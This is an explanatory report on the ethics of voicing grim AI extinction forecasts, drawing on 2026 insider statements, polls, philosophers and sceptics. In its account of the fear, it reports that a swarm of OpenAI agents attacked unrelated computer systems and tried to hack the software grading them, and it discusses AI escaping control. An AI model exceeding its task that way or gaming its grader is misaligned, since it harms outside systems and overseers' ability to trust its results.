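# The ethics of communicating grim AI forecasts to the public and to young people

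## What is being said about AI catastrophe, and who hears it

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may kill everyone or permanently end human control over humanity's future. This report uses "grim forecast" to mean a public statement that such an outcome is likely or has a serious chance of happening. Researchers and campaigners have made grim forecasts for years, mostly to people who sought them out. In September 2026, a handful of posts by AI company staff drew tens of millions of views within two days, and television coverage brought them to more people. The ethical question is how someone who believes a grim forecast should communicate it when most people who hear it can do little about the danger. That includes how bluntly to speak, whom to tell and from what age, and how much reassurance to offer.

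### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In a later post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was no marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear. That post had 24.1 million views two days later, when the news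 site Zeteo collected the thread and the replies in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied to that post less than 90 minutes later. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above ten per cent within the next decade. This figure is his personal estimate, not a measured rate. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that it was heading towards one. His post drew 40.2 million views, well ahead of Coxon's. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) included the lack of a plan in its summary of the story.

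Other staff also spoke under their own names. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, called the fear a common sentiment among colleagues. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to put a probability on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a ten per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Zeteo's collection of nine insiders shows that some current employees hold this view, as well as people who have left. It cannot show how common the view is inside the companies, because Zeteo picked the nine for being alarmed.

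Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up. President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon afterwards called the fears a hoax, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the British blog SmarterArticles.

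Calling the warnings a hoax, rather than a mistake, implies that the people giving them know better. The evidence suggests they are sincere. Coxon gave up his job. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares in the company for a one per cent better chance of survival, though Zeteo's editors, citing Anthropic's stock market listing, pointed out that this is easier to write than to do. Sincere speakers can still be wrong or have interests at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was ready to suppose that Amodei meant every word, but still objected that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed.

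The fear that AI could kill people on that scale has two parts. The first is that AI systems may outgrow their makers' ability to understand and control them. They already do part of the work of building their successors, and Amodei writes that this has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. Coxon told CNN that he was scared by where this could lead, not by what the models can do now. The second is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goals of such a system. Amodei's example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but a swarm with the same faults and much greater abilities might do catastrophic damage, and a superintelligence with goals that conflict with human survival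 might win the conflict. Researchers who do not expect this dispute different steps of the argument. Some think that limits of hardware or slow real-world experiments will soon hold back self-improvement. Others expect engineers to catch and repair dangerous faults while the systems are still weak enough to switch off. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

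### Who believes it

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation POLITICO over three days from 13 September, five days after Coxon's thread. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Given a choice, 48 per cent said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 per cent preferred to carry on.

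Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. His headline greatly overstates the answers. Someone who picks "moderate" has estimated a risk and may not feel terrified. Without that group, the share falls to 37 per cent.

Belief in the danger was already widespread a year earlier. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. According to Android Central, which reproduced the wording, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63 per cent that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. But 60 per cent also thought it likely that AI would help to solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13 per cent of the sample rated both this help and the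 destruction of humanity as likely. They may have expected the help to come first, or they may have chosen "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

There is good reason to suspect the easy box, because the totals swing with the question:

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues, so the belief need not change what anyone does.
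- In a YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the share of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival at 73 per cent.

A person can reasonably be concerned about a one-in-fifty chance of extinction and still deny that extinction is likely, so the figures of 73 per cent and 27 per cent may describe much the same public. Public First's 63 per cent is also weak evidence that belief rose after the September posts, though the SmarterArticles essay treats it as proof. The earlier figures came from other pollsters, who asked different questions. The party gap varies with the wording too. In Public First's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and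 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap on how serious the risks of AI are in general. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called them very serious.

People do consistently want more control over AI and distrust those in charge of it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of adults hold this view and that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of the best-known grim forecasts come from these leaders, so the public hears them from people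 it believes about the danger but otherwise mostly distrusts.

The best American figures on younger listeners come from the Pew Research Center, which did not ask about extinction. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, drew on a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Among those aged 18 to 29, 55 per cent were more concerned, up from 31 per cent in 2021 and 47 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise among people over 30 came before 2024, but concern among the young has continued to grow. Work is a large part of that concern, since 73 per cent of under-30s expect AI to leave fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans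 and AI 2026*, drew on an earlier Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February. They found that 48 per cent of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next two decades, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over.

Both Pew surveys predate Coxon's resignation, so they describe the public mood before the September forecasts and cannot measure the forecasts' effect. None of these pollsters questioned anyone under 18, so the polls don't show how many children have heard that AI may kill them, or how many believe it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a junior high school science teacher in Utah who is frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating AI. Teachers like her may well hear 13-year-olds ask about this risk before any pollster surveys children about it.

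### Lying, misleading, withholding and framing

Anyone who has to answer that 13-year-old has more choices than truth or falsehood, and the moral differences between them matter.

Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. An executive who warned of extinction without believing in it, to make a product look powerful, would be lying, which is roughly what the 26 per cent in Public First's poll suspected. A researcher would also be lying if they thought catastrophe likely but told a class there was no danger. Hubinger's estimate could turn out to be far too high, or a sceptic's far too low, without either having lied.

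A speaker can also mislead, that is, cause a false belief with true statements. Suppose a reporter asks an AI company whether its product could kill everyone, and a spokesman replies with an accurate list of the company's safety teams and what they cost. Many listeners would conclude that the company has a plan to control a superintelligence. They would be wrong if Hubinger's account of Anthropic also fits that company.

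Zeteo's editors asked what had taken the insiders who spoke up in September so long. They thought these insiders had long known of the danger and kept it to themselves. Whether silence wrongs anyone depends on what the silent person owes the listener. A doctor owes more than a stranger on a train does, and it is fair to ask which of the two an AI researcher resembles.

Every speaker, however honest, frames the subject by choosing which true things to say first, most often or most vividly. Amodei opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the diseases that AI could cure in the next five to ten years and turns to the risks in his second paragraph, whereas Hubinger mentioned the death of all humans in his first sentence. Each may have written only what he believes, but a reader who stopped after three lines would get a different picture of the future from each.

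The line between framing and misleading is not sharp. Executives who "couch their phrasing", in Coxon's words, are framing if the audience still understands their fear despite the mild terms, but misleading if it concludes that they are hardly worried. The same sentence can convey that fear to a policy adviser and mislead a child.

### The moral problem

A grim AI forecast may be true, and if enough people hear it in time, they may help prevent what it describes. It may also be false or badly exaggerated, and whether or not it is true, it can frighten people who cannot act on it. People who believe such a forecast must decide what to say without knowing which of these will happen, often to audiences that include both legislators and schoolchildren. There are four competing views on what they should do. Those who favour plain statement argue that people have a right to know what threatens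 their lives, and cannot help avert a danger that experts discuss only among themselves. Those who favour restraint answer that the forecasts are uncertain but are sure to cause fear, so speakers should hold back when listeners can do nothing useful with the news. A third group would lead with hope, discussing what could go well and what people can do before the danger, because they say listeners who despair stop trying. A fourth would have speakers follow the example of a doctor at the bedside, never lying but letting the listener's age, state of mind and wish to know decide how much of the truth to tell and how fast.

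## The case for stating the danger plainly

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants companies to stop racing towards superintelligence. He thinks most people who fear AI are too timid when they talk about it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges them to say what they believe, "loudly and often". He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI that improves itself could wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

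Soares judges the courage of a statement by its content, not its tone, so a speaker can still tell a senator politely that he is free to disagree. The test is whether the speaker names the main danger as they see it, which is different from causing as much alarm as possible. Someone who believes superintelligence will probably kill everyone fails if they warn only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. They also fail if they plead for attention to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, because they do not think the chance is tiny. Saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes if the speaker believes it.

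Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who is also known for voicing despair, followed this advice in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is conditional and leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. Soares writes that the two decided the time was right after politicians in Washington responded well in private meetings. He hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours would take the danger seriously by the end of the year. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), a podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, suggests that most people did not, describing a public that had "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

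### Why tell people at all

Most people would say that those living below a cracked dam have a right to know about the crack, even if nobody can repair it in time. They might want to leave, call their families or confront the engineers, and keeping the crack secret takes those choices away. If this is right, someone who knows about a danger can owe others a warning even when it won't prevent the disaster.

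The weak point of the comparison is that an engineer can show people the crack, whereas a forecast of extinction is a judgement about machines that do not exist yet. A right to know the facts does not obviously include a right to hear every expert's fears. But some of what the public learned in September 2026 was closer to plain fact. Many people building AI think it may kill everyone, which is a fact about them whether or not they are right. Evan Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The right to know covers these disclosures more securely than it covers anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

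A second argument, about democracy, is that legislators deciding whether to restrain AI companies cannot weigh a danger nobody has described to them. Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he puts it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the already mild bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing companies. Both were talking about AI as an ordinary growing industry, which Soares took to mean that they had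 not heard the real reason for such laws.

Neither man had a vote on a California bill, and Soares concedes that the episode fits his friend's reading as well as his own. The democratic argument does not depend on the episode. Had the milder bill passed, legislators would have voted for it without knowing how great a danger some of its supporters had in mind. Soares also reports that members of Congress praised his book in private but that none would endorse it publicly, and voters cannot hold representatives to opinions they share only in private.

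The third argument is that softened warnings sound insincere. Soares asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. Listeners notice the mismatch and look for another motive, such as protecting large companies from competition. He adds that people pick up on embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief teaches listeners that it is shameful.

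Soares's best evidence is the response to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Soares acknowledges that the responses were filtered, since most famous people who received a cold email did not answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Seven people is also a small sample, and praise for a book is not evidence of a changed vote. Still, the endorsements are some evidence against the fear that people who speak bluntly will simply be ridiculed.

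One reader agreed with Soares that people should state their concerns plainly, but objected to acting as if those concerns were obvious when the listener finds them strange. The listener may feel taken for an idiot and lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious". Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. This matters for candour because presenting a disputed forecast as common sense misleads listeners about how much agreement there is.

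Campaigners have turned the argument into practical advice. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* tells volunteers to begin with something the listener already cares about, such as climate change or aeroplane safety, and to move from what AI can do now to what it may do later. It tells them to quote the people who build AI, for authority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. The guide also tells volunteers to admit uncertainty and finish with something the listener can do. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends plain words, such as "human extinction" instead of "existential risk".

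This gradual approach passes Soares's test if the speaker finishes. A volunteer who starts with facial recognition and runs out of time leaves the listener worried about surveillance rather than extinction. ControlAI also suggests saying that campaigners are not asking for "a specially hard regime for AI", only for the standards that apply to other high-risk engineering. That invites the suspicion Soares describes, because someone who has just heard that AI may kill everyone might well wonder why campaigners aren't asking for stricter rules.

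### The courage to be afraid

Most of the philosophy behind blunt warnings predates the AI debate and began with the atomic bomb. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought that people feared the bomb too little. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he traces this to a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, he writes, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". Because fear on the right scale does not come naturally, he urges people to work at it and "have the courage to be afraid".

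Anders also blamed the division of labour. People assume that the bomb is the responsibility of politicians and generals, and because they aren't allowed to interfere, they come to think they don't need to. Anders answered that nobody is competent to decide on the end of the world, so everyone has the same right and duty to raise the alarm. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his most provocative version of this: "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself." In Real Life's *Balance of Terrors*, Zachary Loeb explains that Anders wanted this fear to lead to action, driving people "into the streets instead of under cover".

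Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* applies the idea to AI companies whose staff warn of extinction while building the technology they warn about. Anders would have expected this behavior, which many observers find absurd, because he thought people could do their jobs without grasping the consequences. His work is less helpful for dealing with people who doubt the danger. The bomb had already destroyed two cities by 1957, so anyone unconcerned about it then was ignoring a known danger, whereas someone unconcerned about superintelligence may have considered the argument and found it weak, which is not cowardice. Anders also sets no limit on how much fear people should feel. He asks for fear in proportion to the death of everyone, although he thought people could not respond emotionally to more than one death.

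Hans Jonas, who had studied alongside Anders, offered a rule for choosing between forecasts. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains the reasoning in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas argues that because modern technology can do damage on a scale that nobody can foresee well, people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He bases the rule on a principle he treats as an axiom, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. On this view, a promise that AI will cure cancer cannot outweigh a serious chance that it will kill everyone, however attractive the odds. The rule gives less guidance when either choice could lead to doom, for instance if someone argues that humanity needs advanced AI to survive the next pandemic.

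Jonas advised people on which forecast to act on, but his views on what to tell the public make him an awkward ally for advocates of candor. He considered that leaders facing an ecological crisis might need Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the common good, if the truth proved too hard to bear. Then he wondered whether this underrated people: "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire". Dinneen reads the talk of lies and tyranny as a warning, meant to make readers change course before anyone needs such methods. Even on that generous reading, Jonas cared about getting the public to act in time, and he valued truthfulness mainly as a better way to achieve that.

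### Warnings that are meant to fail

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up both men's work and asked why people ignore warnings they have no reason to doubt. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. The crowd asks who has died, and he tells them that they have. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

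A warning ordinarily describes what will happen unless somebody acts, and it succeeds if the event never happens. Dupuy thinks such warnings fail to move people because people do not treat a merely possible future as real. "We do not believe what we know", he writes in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to think of the catastrophe as already fixed and look back on it from afterwards, as Noah does, while working to stop it. Dupuy acknowledges that if the speaker is too convincing, listeners may take the disaster as settled and forget that the purpose was to prevent it.

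A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent but talks as though everyone were already dead is trying to make people believe something the researcher does not. This is harmless as a private exercise of the imagination, but in public it misleads unless the audience knows it is a performance. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an ordinary conditional warning.

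People who warn of a catastrophe can expect little thanks whether or not it comes. Dupuy says that people may accuse the prophet of causing the catastrophe if it happens, and that they laugh if it doesn't. Jonas thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists because things turned out well, since their warnings might have prevented the catastrophe. If governments restrict AI in 2027 and everyone is alive in 2050, many people will say that the grim forecasts were hysterical, and nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the restrictions.

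That defence is fair to good warnings, but it protects bad ones equally well. Someone who was wrong about AI could also claim in 2050 to have saved the world. Dupuy mentions traffic reports, which send drivers away from the busiest roads and so make their own forecasts less accurate. Traffic reports are repeated every day, so listeners can still learn over time whether a station is any good. A forecast of extinction can't be tested repeatedly in this way. The best a speaker can do is say beforehand what the forecast depends on and what people should expect to see along the way, such as AI systems escaping their makers' control more often as they grow more capable. People can check some of this while they are still deciding what to do.

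### When there is a duty to warn

Soares says that people should speak. A duty to warn is a stronger claim because it implies that keeping quiet is wrong. The best-known legal statement of such a duty is the Supreme Court of California's ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a university hospital in Berkeley in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly held Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

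The court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the victim, which may mean warning her. The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists' predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The judges answered that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary ones. They also held that confidentiality does not justify silence when the public is in danger.

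Much of this seems to suit an AI researcher who is bound by a confidentiality agreement and unsure of the forecast. Telling the authorities did not settle the matter in Berkeley, either. Dupuy complains that experts on climate change informed one government after another, to no effect, and kept away from the public for fear of causing panic. But the case differs from AI in several ways:

- The duty depended on a special relationship, in this case between therapist and patient. The police had none with Poddar or Tarasoff, so the court found that they had no duty to warn her. An academic or campaigner outside the AI companies is legally more like the police.
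- An AI company is not in the therapist's position, because it is making the danger itself. Its first duty is to avoid endangering people, and it cannot discharge that duty by telling them about it.
- Tarasoff was one identifiable person who could have stayed with friends or moved away. Nobody can move away from a superintelligence.
- An unnecessary warning in Berkeley would have harmed mainly one patient. An unnecessary warning about AI may frighten millions of people. The court also told therapists to disclose no more than they had to, and to do so discreetly.

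The law therefore cannot settle whether researchers have a moral duty to warn the public about AI. Such a duty plausibly requires that the harm is grave, the evidence is good enough, listeners can do something about the harm, and nobody better placed is already warning them.

The first condition is clearly met, because no harm is graver than the death of everyone. The second, which concerns evidence, is the most disputed. The evidence should not have to be strong when so much is at stake, just as people leave a building when an alarm sounds even though most alarms are false. But some evidence is still necessary, or anyone who believed the apocalypse was coming would have a duty to warn the public. The AI forecasts have much better support than such a belief. People with inside knowledge of the technology hold them for reasons that others can examine, and the faults that worry them have already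 shown up in small incidents. This is enough to oblige a researcher to say that there is a serious danger, but not to oblige anyone to say that extinction is certain.

Whether listeners can act depends on who they are. A legislator can vote for a law, and a company's board can delay a model. One citizen's letter does little by itself, but campaigns that change laws are made up of people in that position. Anders would add that people feel powerless partly because experts tell them the subject is none of their business. A ten-year-old plainly cannot act, so nobody has a duty to seek out children of that age and warn them about superintelligence, but adults still should not lie to a child who asks.

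The fourth condition has become harder to meet. Nobel laureates and company heads have issued the general warning, and tens of millions of people have seen it, so one more researcher repeating it adds little. An employee who knows something that outsiders do not, such as the state of a company's safety plans, is in a different position, because no one is better placed to report it. The duty to speak is therefore strongest for insiders who can share what they know first-hand with people who can use it. Others who believe a grim forecast may speak, and may do good by speaking, but they usually do no wrong by staying silent.

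### The sum that always favours speaking

Some people would skip these conditions and compare the harms directly. Suppose that a talk about AI catastrophe reaches a million people and distresses one per cent of them, or 10,000 people, so badly that each loses the equivalent of a tenth of a year of good life. The total loss is 1,000 life-years. If a catastrophe would take 40 years from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion life-years. The talk would then do more good than harm if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about three in a billion, even if future generations count for nothing.

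The numbers are invented, but they can still be persuasive. Doubling the distress only doubles the threshold, to six in a billion. Even if each of the million listeners lost a whole year of good life, the threshold would be about three in a million.

This should make us suspicious, because a calculation that can justify so much harm can justify almost anything. Suppose the speaker believes the risk is ten per cent but says ninety, because ninety gets more people to write to their representatives. The extra fear might triple the harm to 3,000 life-years, but the calculation would still favour the lie if it cut the risk by just nine in a billion. The same reasoning would permit forged evidence, or a campaign to terrify schoolchildren so that they pressure their parents. The usual reply is that lies are discovered and destroy trust, which is often true, but it makes honesty depend on the chance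 of getting caught. The right to know rules out exaggeration more directly, because someone who inflates a danger denies people the truth they are entitled to.

The sum also leaves out the possibility that talking about the risk could increase it, which Soares's own examples suggest. As an example of plain speech, he cites a developer who thinks that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but is building it anyway, believing "I'll do it better than the next guy". He also quotes Vance, who had read an AI catastrophe scenario and was asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance did not know, and worried that China would carry on. A politician persuaded that superintelligence is near and immensely powerful may decide to get it first.

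Suppose, then, that a talk will either lower or raise the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, a change worth 320,000 life-years either way. If the chance of lowering it is 51 per cent, the expected gain is 6,400 life-years, well above the 1,000 lost to distress. If the chance is 49 per cent, the talk does an expected 6,400 life-years of harm, in addition to the distress. Whether the talk does good or harm thus depends on a difference of two percentage points that no one knows how to measure. Speakers who rely on this calculation therefore need some reason to believe that giving this message to this audience will make the world safer. Such a reason is easier to find for a committee of legislators than for a school assembly.

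## The case for restraint

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. In an interview on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called it "incredibly destructive" for company heads to tell an already frightened public that AI could kill everyone. He also said that people who work in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

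People who want fewer grim forecasts often make three separate complaints at once. The first is that the forecasts have no good basis. The second is that they hurt the people who hear them, whether or not they are true. The third is about the speakers, and its sharpest version is that companies that keep building AI have no right to frighten everyone else about it. A good answer to one complaint may not answer the other two.

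### Forecasts without a good basis

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the CNN presenter who had interviewed him not to worry about extinction. Marcus is critical of the AI industry. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, though not the later one-sentence statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He expects AI to cost lives and thinks self-regulation by companies is not enough, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

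*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) grants more than most sceptics do, accepting that many people in the AI companies mean what they say and presuming that superintelligence will arrive eventually. But even if a superintelligence wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, Marcus argues, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he has never seen a sophisticated attempt. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best so far but finds it unconvincing. He thinks the forecasters know their own technology but almost nothing about war.

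This is a fair demand, but forecasters who describe a route seem to be writing fiction, and those who don't seem to have no basis for their forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped to write, describes a route. In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this passage at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He had already called most such scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even though it makes the story easier to picture.

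An honest speaker claims no more than their reasons support. Marcus's objection is strongest against forecasts of extinction, because an AI would have to kill everyone, even the crews of submarines. It is much weaker against the forecast that people will permanently lose control of their future. A speaker whose reasons support only that forecast should not say that everyone will die.

Pinker objects more generally that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can increase until a machine knows everything. He argues that any system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) devotes much of its reply to Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after someone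 adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 answered correctly, and a recent OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI is about to stop improving, but it does not answer Marcus, who disputes what a superintelligence could do to people, not whether one is coming.

Philip Ball, a British science writer, blames journalists for not asking where the forecasts come from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, October 2026), he notes that when Hinton backed Evan Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball says the number seems "plucked out of thin air", and he considers the reliability of such numbers a serious problem in itself. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he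 recalls CNN asking Coxon how extinction might happen. Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked another company, an answer Ball thought anyone could have given without inside knowledge. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI for that incident because its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

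Mitchell's account shifts concern from the machine to its owners. A reader can accept all of it and still fear that companies will be just as careless with much stronger systems.

The most scholarly version of the argument, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), predates the September posts. It retells a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. Jecker and colleagues anticipate the reply that even an uncertain chance of so grave a harm deserves attention, and they ask, "what exactly are the odds?" They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's admission that there are no actuarial statistics for AI like those for asteroid strikes. But not knowing the odds doesn't show that they are small. Jecker and colleagues also suppose, without offering statistics, that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant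 infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, and that AI is at least as likely to bring enormous benefits.

Disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe does not justify keeping that risk from the public unless sceptics can show that it is negligible, which none of these writers does. An airline could not hide from passengers that some of its engineers put an aircraft's chance of crashing at one per cent just because others thought the figure too high. The sceptics do show that it is careless to present extinction as settled or to put a confident date on it. Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a reason to discount his dates, but his arguments are still worth reading because, as Shariatmadari (2025) observes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, a forecaster can be "overconfident, inconsistent,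 a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

In the traditional text of the Buddhist story, the lion stops the stampede by telling the animals not to be afraid, but only after he has traced the rumour back to the hare, gone to the tree and found the fruit whose fall frightened her. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so people who tell the public not to be afraid have not made a comparable check.

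Part of the paper fits the current forecasts badly. Jecker and colleagues treat the possible victims mainly as people of the distant future, and argue that those who never exist suffer no wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) respond by arguing for a bioethics that spans generations. A forecast about the next ten years matters whichever side is right, because nearly everyone whom AI might kill by 2036 is already alive, and many of them are at school.

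### Harm to the people who hear them

A warning can do harm even if it is correct. Yann LeCun and François Chollet made this point in 2023 or 2024, when LeCun worked at Meta and Chollet at Google. LeCun accepted that nobody should dismiss a risk because it is frightening, and that fear can focus people on finding solutions. But he thought prophecies of doom were having the opposite effect, and that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". Chollet had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement, some because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expected it to bring abundance for everyone.

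The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports these remarks along with messages from an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Members described months of grief, and one had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. A critic who blames a "malicious ideology" for their state selected and shared the messages. Fear had made the members miserable, but their messages are poor evidence that it makes people give up, because the writers had joined a campaign's forum.

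Chollet's example of people who stop saving for retirement is closer to resignation. Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten or twenty per cent will probably grow old and need a pension. People who stop saving seem to have heard "a serious chance" as "certain", and careful speakers can help prevent that mistake.

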